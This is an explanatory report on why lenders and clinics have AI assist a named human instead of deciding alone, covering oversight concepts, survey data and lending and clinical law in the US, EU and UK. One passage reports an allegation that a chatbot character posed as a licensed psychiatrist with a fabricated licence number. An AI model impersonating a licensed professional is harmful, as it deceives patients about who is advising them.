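# Why lenders and clinics prefer AI that assists a named human to AI that decides alone

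## What separates an assisted workflow from an autonomous decision?

Banks, insurers, hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about loans, insurance claims and treatment. In an assisted workflow, the AI gathers information, drafts, scores or recommends, and a person decides each case. An autonomous decision takes effect on a customer or patient without a person approving that case first. Institutions reviewing a proposal for an autonomous system often approve only an assisted version, in which a named person decides and is accountable for the result.

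That preference has limits. Automated decisions are common in consumer credit, where someone who applies online for a credit card or small loan often gets an answer within seconds, without any employee of the lender reading the application. Resistance to autonomy is strongest towards generative AI (models that produce text and other content) and AI agents (systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal, such as looking up an account and then moving money). It is also strong for clinical acts, such as prescribing, and for adverse decisions (those that go against the person concerned), such as refusing a loan, treatment or insurance claim.

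### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks her bank for £12,000 to replace her van. The assisted and autonomous designs start the same way. Software reads the application form, fetches her credit history and works out her income from a year of bank statements. A statistical model then estimates a 9% chance that she will fall behind on the repayments. The bank lends only when that estimate is below 7%.

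In the autonomous design, the software compares the two figures, refuses the loan and emails the plumber the main reasons. Nobody at the bank knows about her case at that point. Perhaps the statements show two months without income because she was recovering from an operation, and the model treated the gap as a sign of a failing business. An employee would open the file only after she had worked that out for herself and complained.

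In the assisted workflow, the software stops one step earlier. It sends a draft refusal to an underwriter, the bank employee who judges loan applications, along with the estimate, the facts that raised it and the statements. The underwriter notices the gap, phones the plumber and approves the loan based on her answer. Departing from the AI's recommendation in this way is called an override. He could also have agreed with the draft and refused the loan. Either way, the plumber receives no decision until the underwriter has acted.

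### One prescription renewal

A man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, requests a renewal through his clinic's app. The AI checks his dose, his recent blood-pressure readings, his last kidney and potassium tests and the other medicines on his record. In the assisted workflow, the AI drafts a 90-day renewal, and a physician reads it and signs or changes it before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the autonomous design, the AI sends the prescription itself, and the physician may come across the entry in the record days later.

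Suppose a hospital put the man on spironolactone last month and the clinic's record does not yet show it. The two medicines together can raise the potassium in his blood to a dangerous level. Software that relies on the record will miss this. A physician might catch it by asking the patient whether anything has changed, but a physician who signs from the same record without asking will miss it too. The assisted design makes it possible to catch the error, but whether that happens depends on the reviewer.

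The two mistakes also differ in reversibility, meaning how much of the harm people can undo later and how often they actually do. The bank can still lend to the plumber next month, but it can't give back the work she lost because she had no van. The clinic can cancel a prescription, but only until the patient starts taking the tablets.

### Reviewer, named owner and institution

The underwriter and the physician are reviewers who approve, change or reject the AI's output in individual cases. The named owner is the person accountable within the institution for the system and its results. At the bank this might be the head of consumer credit risk, who doesn't review the plumber's application but has to explain why the model turns down so many self-employed applicants. In a small practice, one physician may be both reviewer and owner. The institution carries the legal responsibility towards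 the customer or patient, though a physician who signs a prescription also has professional duties of her own.

Firms often spread the owner's role across several people. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. Of the firms using AI, 84% had an accountable person or persons for their overall AI framework. Accountability for individual uses of AI was less clear, with 72% of firms allocating it to executive leadership, 64% to developers and data science teams and 57% to users in the business. Most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. A firm can therefore have a named owner for AI in general and still struggle to say who is accountable for a particular model. Under the FCA's guidance of October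 2026, the regulator will expect a firm to be able to explain who has day-to-day oversight of its AI models and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The institution has the same responsibility under either design. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, recognised in November 2026 that using AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations, the National Law Review reports. Four UK regulators issued a joint statement in October on personal AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They said an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

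Academic writing is often vague about these roles. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that the literature tends to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. This vagueness can hurt the reviewer. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that clinicians in the loop can become scapegoats for failures that began in the AI's opaque behaviour.

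### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

An assisted workflow puts a human in the loop. According to the National Law Review, the OCC uses this term to mean that a person reviews and approves an output or action before the bank implements it. A human on the loop actively monitors a system that operates independently and has the practical ability to intervene. After-the-fact review uses appeals, sampling or audits to examine decisions that have already taken effect.

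If the bank ran the autonomous design with a human on the loop, an analyst would watch the figures for the whole system. The analyst would notice if a faulty update cut approvals from 60% to 35% overnight, and could switch the system off. One wrong refusal would not show up in those figures. Only after-the-fact review would catch it, if the plumber appealed or her case was in the sample that the bank rechecked.

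Authors use the terms differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve "on the loop" for low-risk systems, but their example, from clinical trials, combines autonomous decisions with an assisted workflow. Software processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags the cases it cannot handle, such as those where the seriousness or cause is in doubt, for a person to resolve. Similarly, a bank may let software approve loans outright and send every proposed refusal to an underwriter. The approvals are then autonomous decisions and the refusals come from an assisted workflow, although the same model scored all the applications.

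### Degrees of autonomy

Medicine has a formal scale for how much of the work AI does. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US physicians use to report their services for payment. The AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* explains that since 2022 a taxonomy in the code set has classified AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, according to the work the AI does for the physician. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* records that in May 2026 the panel in charge of the codes accepted revisions that distinguish the categories more clearly.

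The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*, which predates the revision, defines assistive AI as AI that detects clinically relevant data without analysing them or generating a conclusion, so the physician has to interpret them. It defines augmentative AI as AI that also analyses or quantifies the data. *The Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiographic Detection of Congenital Heart Defects in the Fetus* illustrates the levels with heart scans. Software that measures how the heart deforms is assistive, software that converts the measurement into a summary figure reflecting a heart attack is augmentative, and software that makes the clinical decision without a doctor is autonomous. On this scale, the 9% estimate in the plumber's file would be an augmentative output.

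An earlier text of the AMA's *Appendix S* divided the autonomous category again, into three levels. The prescription renewal could sit at any point on the scale:

| Category | What the AI does | The renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data | Picks out the last potassium result and the current medicines |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies the data | Calculates a risk score for continuing the medicine |
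| Autonomous, Level I | Draws a conclusion and offers options, which need a physician's action to implement | Recommends a 90-day renewal and waits for a signature |
| Autonomous, Level II | Initiates options with an alert and a chance to override; a physician may still need to act | Schedules the prescription for 6 p.m. and alerts the physician, who can stop it |
| Autonomous, Level III | Initiates management, which a physician must take the initiative to contest | Sends the prescription; a physician who disagrees has to notice and cancel it |

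The AMA's "autonomous" category includes systems that don't make autonomous decisions. At Level I the AI reaches the conclusion, but it takes effect only when the physician signs, so this is still an assisted workflow. A practical test is what happens if the physician does nothing. The patient then gets the tablets at Level III but not at Level I. Level II can be either an assisted workflow or an autonomous decision. If the 6 p.m. prescription goes out unless someone objects, it is an autonomous decision with a human on the loop.

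This test covers only the design on paper. If the physician has 240 drafted renewals to sign in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, even if she sees no patients. If she signs them all as drafted, the software has in effect decided every case, although she formally did, because her patients receive exactly what it recommended, only later. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Another is nominal review, which is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to reject the output. The OCC cautions that an approval process that is little more than a click may not provide meaningful oversight, and the FCA considers it good practice not to treat oversight as a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

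Even a careful physician will agree with a model that is nearly always right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is a formality. To tell, one would have to know what the physician does with the drafts that are wrong.

### How common each design is

In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of the AI uses that firms reported. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software can make a range of decisions by itself but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decision-making.

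That last figure looks low given how common instant decisions are in consumer credit, probably in part because the survey counted uses of AI rather than decisions. A model that decides a million card applications counts once, as does a tool that sorts incoming post. Many of the uses also had little to do with lending. The most common purpose, reported by 41% of respondents, was optimising internal processes. The survey does not report what share of loan applications lenders decide automatically.

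In the two regulators' successor survey, published in October 2026, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement. This matches the 2% from 2024 only by coincidence, because the earlier figure was a share of uses rather than firms.

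"Broad autonomy" is also a narrow category. It excludes agents that act within fixed rules, though these may well act without anyone approving the case. Nearly half of the firms had one. Firms hold back much more where customers' outcomes are at stake. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% expected to use agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting deployments planned for the coming year. Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) states that the ten largest users among all 196 respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported.

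Other industries appear less cautious. EY (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders with Oxford Economics and found that 41% of organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The respondents came from many kinds of organisation, so the figures do not measure practice in lending or healthcare.

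Medicine has no equally direct count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* traces its growth through successive reviews, from 64 devices through 2020 to 691 by October 2023 and 1,016 in a later analysis. Those reviews sort devices by features such as medical specialty and task, and the tasks give some indication of autonomy. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists detecting and triaging findings on images, reducing noise in scans, spotting irregular heartbeats and predicting risk, and most of these can inform a clinician's decision without replacing it. Billing codes suggest the same, since the AI codes that the AMA lists as new for 2025, for heart measurements, chest imaging and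 prostate biopsy, all describe augmentative analysis.

The closest thing to a count of systems by autonomy covers surgical robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of FDA-cleared robots at the lowest of five levels, where the surgeon has complete control, and 6% at the third, where the robot performs tasks itself under a surgeon's supervision. The surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci system, which dominates chest surgery, so these percentages are a poor guide to software that diagnoses or prescribes.

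## What does the law demand when AI decides on a loan?

Lenders in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom may let software refuse a loan if they meet certain conditions. Some laws require the lender to give the applicant a reason. Others give the applicant access to a human or hold the lender accountable for its models. Only the rules on human involvement directly affect the choice between AI that decides alone and AI that assists a person, and most of those rules allow human involvement to begin after the refusal.

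### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The main US rule is Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The official commentary, which BankersOnline's *Part 1002* reproduces, applies the regulation to all credit evaluation, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system". A lender can therefore comply without having a person make the loan decision.

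A lender that uses AI to decide on a loan must be able to give reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. A refusal must include the specific principal reasons or notice of the applicant's right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the plumber who wanted a van had applied in the United States, and her business took in no more than $1 million a year, she would have had nearly the same protection as a consumer, though the lender could have told her of the refusal by phone.

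The reasons a lender gives must also match how it made the decision. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses a loan based on a score may disclose only factors that the system scored, and must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant will not see how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to her creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against her.

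The commentary accepts several ways of picking the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and the plumber scores 178:

| Factor | Plumber's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of income | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 46 | 6 |
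| Existing debts | 58 | 55 | none |
| Payment record | 60 | 56 | none |
| Total | 178 | 202 | 24 |

The notice would list regularity of income first and perhaps length of credit history second. That would at least point the plumber to the two months she was off work, though she would have to work out the rest herself.

The arithmetic is easy here because each factor has its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. A gap in income might count heavily against an applicant with no savings but hardly at all against one with plenty. The lender then needs another technique to estimate how much each input contributed, and two techniques can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

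Adding a human reviewer does not reduce this duty. When a person decides, the commentary requires reasons that relate to what that person actually reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and an underwriter refuses the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. So the underwriter has to record his reasons, and a letter that software fills in from the model's top factors may be wrong.

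People can give the wrong reason for refusing a loan even when no AI is involved. One bank's underwriters refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income because the bank doubted that the income would continue. The bank asked ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's magazine, what reason to write. The magazine's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised against "insufficient income", since that was not the actual reason, and suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income.

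### What the CFPB withdrew and what it changed

The CFPB once had guidance specifically on AI refusals. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form when the real reason is something else.

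Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among them. The National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the Bureau did not question the documents' content or conclusions. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the Bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though the Bureau decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Lenders have lost an official explanation of how the rule applies to AI, but the rule itself is in the regulation, so a lender whose model cannot yield accurate reasons still has no lawful way to write the notice.

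The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which are for groups that lenders have underserved. It does not cover the duty to give reasons.

Disparate impact matters most for AI. It arises when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For instance, a model that lowers applicants' scores for gaps in income might refuse more women who have returned from maternity leave. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination and has removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B.

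Two lawsuits contest the amended rule. The first was filed in Washington in May. Its plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written argument continues until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The Bureau urged the judge to uphold the rule in November, Perera (2026) reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*. The second suit began in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The amended rule was still in effect in November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

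If the Bureau loses, ECOA still protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, as National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains. This protection covers only ECOA, and lenders can still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq points out. States are also writing their own AI rules. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

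Federal supervisors are also still interested in models. National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* notes that the CFPB's revised examination procedures drop disparate impact but keep a module on the risks of models. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

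These legal requirements give a lender little reason to have an underwriter review the model's decisions. A lender finds proxies for protected traits, such as race, by comparing outcomes across thousands of applications, and an underwriter reading one file cannot see that pattern. The underwriter's overrides can also create a fair-lending risk.

### The lender's responsibility for its models

Many lenders buy their scores or models from outside companies. Regulation B still requires the creditor to give reasons, and the federal banking agencies said in June 2023 joint guidance that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to follow the law. The commentary to Regulation B makes one narrow exception for a lender whose vendor sends an incorrect refusal notice. The lender is not liable if it gave the vendor accurate information in time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent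 such errors. A lender that never knew why the vendor's model refused the applicant could not meet those conditions.

A lender cannot pass on a credit agency's explanation as its own reasons for refusing a loan. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it. The CFPB treats this as an addition to the lender's duty to explain its refusal, because the factors behind a score may differ from the lender's reasons.

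Bank supervisors also have expectations about the models themselves. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) (Bulletin 2026-13) lists the main topics as model development, testing, validation, monitoring, governance and controls. The guidance also covers products that a bank buys from vendors. A bank can do this work as an institution whether or not anyone reads individual applications.

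The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that conventional machine learning is still covered. The definition would therefore cover only part of the system at the plumber's bank. The software that estimates a 9% chance of missed repayments is a model, but the comparison with the 7% limit is a fixed rule and falls outside the guidance. An AI agent that reads her bank statements and drafts the refusal would also fall outside it, even if the agent affects the outcome more than the limit does.

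Even where the guidance applies, the OCC states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. For the excluded tools, a footnote quoted by the software vendor Roval AI in *SR 26-2 lands* leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on the subject, and the OCC gave its examiners a separate AI framework in November. Until there is a settled standard for testing an agent, a cautious compliance team may well prefer to have a person approve what the agent proposes, though the guidance doesn't require it.

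### The European right to a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they don't object.

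The prohibition has three exceptions. A lender may decide automatically if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Data-protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly and expect the lender to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, but they accept that a very large volume of applications can make routine human involvement impractical.

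A European bank can run an autonomous system under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, or it can give a person a real part in each decision so that the article doesn't apply. The second option looks simple if an underwriter's signature counts as human involvement, but since December 2023 banks have had good reason to doubt that it does.

### Why a signature is not enough after SCHUFA

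The case, C-634/21, began when a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only gave them information. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as the automated decision.

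The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The article also requires the processing to be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software had produced the figure by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from her data. The last condition was a significant effect on the applicant. Here the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It concluded that a score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

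The Court was also unwilling to count only the lender's final act as the decision, because that would have left a gap in the woman's protection. She would have had a right to information from the lender, but the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have owed her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

Sometimes the agency's software calculates a score, and an underwriter looks at it and signs the refusal. If he refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, the bank draws strongly on the score, and the score itself is the decision. No human took part in producing it, and the underwriter's signing afterwards doesn't change that.

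The underwriter's independence from the score could change the analysis. Suppose 1,000 applicants have poor scores. A bank that refuses 985 of them is close to the pattern in the German case, while a bank that refuses 600 after looking at the applicants' income and circumstances has a much better argument that its staff decide. The Court set no percentage, so lenders between those two cannot be sure how the law would treat them.

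The ruling concerned an outside agency. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker for a bank that calculates its own score, because the bank knows how it did so. But the guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 support much the same conclusion. They require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a bank's staff routinely apply the software's output and have no real influence on the result, the decision is still automated.

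A high rate of agreement with the model does not show whether underwriters are reviewing its recommendations or just approving them, because careful underwriters will also agree with a very accurate model. A bank that relies on its underwriters to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR should keep evidence of what they looked at and what they did when the model was wrong.

Under *SCHUFA*, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

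### What the applicant may learn

A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22, concerned the explanation a person can demand after an automated decision. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be. The plumber could then learn that she would have got the loan with two more months of regular income, which is more useful than the phrase "regularity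 of income" that would satisfy Regulation B.

A company that claims the disputed information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure. *Dun & Bradstreet* therefore gives lenders a reason to use models they can explain. An underwriter who doesn't understand the score would not help the lender meet its duty to explain the decision.

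### A human on request and a human in charge

Consumer borrowers in the EU have a further right under the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not the decision was solely automated. An applicant whose file an underwriter has read can still invoke the right if the lender also used software to assess her.

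The applicant may ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her about any automated processing it used and about her right to human assessment. The directive therefore requires lenders to employ people who can reconsider cases, but since all of this can happen after the refusal, those people don't have to approve each case first.

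The directive applies to lenders through national law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt their legislation, and France did so by ordinance in September 2025. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It would not help the plumber even if she lived in Lyon, because she wants the van for her business. Article 22 of the GDPR would help her there, since it protects any individual.

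The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

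A lender can meet these duties with a human on the loop. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have confirmed it, but there is no equivalent rule for credit. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, so for now they influence how lenders design systems more than what lenders must do.

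### The looser British rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer has to fit an ordinary automated refusal into one of the three European exceptions, but it still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, as it would for any other use. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which could matter if the bank's software inferred from hospital payments in the plumber's statements that she had been ill.

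In return, the lender must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With these safeguards, an AI could lawfully refuse her van loan on its own in Britain, and a human would become involved after the decision.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, because it was decided after the UK left the EU, but a bank whose underwriters sign whatever the score indicates would also struggle to show meaningful involvement under the Act. The consequences would be less serious than for a German bank, because the British bank could still decide automatically if it provided the safeguards, without needing an exception.

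### Which rules favour a human decider

None of these laws requires a lender to involve a person in every credit decision, but they differ in how much a lender gains by doing so.

| Rule | Main demand on the lender | Legal gain from having a person decide each case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific and accurate reasons | None; the person's own reasons need recording |
| SR 26-2 | Sound management of models, as non-binding guidance | None in the guidance |
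| GDPR Article 22 | An exception, usually with access to a human | Large, if the person has real influence |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review on request | Small; the right applies anyway |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people able to oversee the system | Some; it is one way to organise oversight |
| UK automated-decision rules | Information, representations and human intervention | Moderate; the safeguards fall away if involvement is meaningful |

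Article 22 of the GDPR gives lenders the strongest legal reason to have a human decide. A compliance team in Frankfurt may be unsure whether its system qualifies for the exception for decisions "necessary" for a loan contract. It can avoid the question by giving underwriters real discretion. If the underwriters only sign off on the system's decisions, the bank pays for their work and may still need the exception. In London the same team would gain less from using underwriters and could spend the money on a good appeals process instead.

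Federal lending law puts almost no pressure on a team in New York to involve a person in the decision. The team's legal work is mostly giving accurate reasons for decisions, testing the model and keeping records, and including an underwriter adds work to all three. If the bank still insists on a named person, it must have a reason other than a statutory right to a human, such as wanting to know who will answer for the system's failures. British law makes that accountability explicit for senior managers in finance.

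## What does the law demand when AI acts in clinical care?

United States law is stricter about who decides on treatment than about who decides on loans. State licensing law reserves acts such as diagnosing and prescribing for people with a professional licence. Federal device law also determines whether clinical AI software needs FDA authorisation before a company may sell it. Complying with one does not help with the other, so a system with FDA authorisation may still not be allowed to prescribe. Both are easier to comply with if a clinician decides each case.

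### Acts reserved to licensed people

An app can collect a patient's blood-pressure readings and draft a prescription renewal, but only a licensed prescriber can authorise it. Under many states' licensing laws, offering a diagnosis, recommending treatment or even using a protected title may also count as unauthorised practice, according to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Holland & Knight.

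On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, whose users chat with invented characters. The board alleges that one character, "Emilie", claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a fabricated licence number and offered to conduct psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight call this the first action in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine. The company says its characters are for entertainment and points to its disclaimers.

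Governor Gavin Newsom has signed California's Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, a law specifically about AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. Its first main rule covers decision-support software that informs a patient's care. It requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The second rule forbids them to let AI independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed people. A physician who breaks either rule answers to a state medical board, according to the digest of the bill that CalMatters publishes.

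The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that the July version of the bill also banned using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. Without such a ban, a clinic could have an untrained assistant carry out the software's instructions, so a human would be involved but no one qualified would have judged the case.

Neither rule depends on how well the software performs. A renewal system that made fewer mistakes than the average Californian physician would still be unlawful if it prescribed alone. The argument for this is that a board can examine and discipline a licence holder, and a patient can sue one for malpractice. A sceptic might answer that licensing also protects the professions from competition, and that the California Nurses Association sponsored the bill.

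States can relax their own licensing rules, as Utah has done for several prescribing pilots, but they cannot waive federal law. The federal Ryan Haight Act generally requires at least one in-person medical evaluation before anyone prescribes a controlled substance, such as an opioid, over the internet.

### The exemption for decision support

Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

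1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

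The fourth criterion influences product design the most. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the algorithm works and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. For the man on lisinopril, the physician might see his last potassium result, the guideline the software applied and a note that his list of medicines was six months old. That note could prompt her to ask about recent changes and learn about the spironolactone.

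The physician also needs time to review the recommendation. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, partly because urgency increases automation bias. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of a future heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.

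The FDA's January 2026 guidance revised its 2022 approach, moving most of the discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is the same, and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The other change is more important for reviewers. Previously, exempt software could offer only a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares clinicians from reading implausible alternatives, but it may also make it easier for them to approve a recommendation without thinking, because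 they don't have to choose from a list.

Five versions of the renewal software show how the two gates favour an assisted design:

| What the software does | Licensing law | Device law |
|---|---|---|
| Lists options for the physician, with their basis | The physician prescribes | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| Drafts one renewal for her to sign | The physician prescribes | No enforcement if only one option is appropriate and it meets the other criteria |
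| Also checks a heart trace for signs of high potassium | The physician prescribes | A device, because it analyses a signal |
| Advises the patient directly to continue his tablets | May count as unlicensed practice | A device, though the FDA does not enforce its rules against every such tool |
| Sends the prescription itself | Unlawful unless the state allows it | Outside the exemption, because it replaces the physician's judgment |

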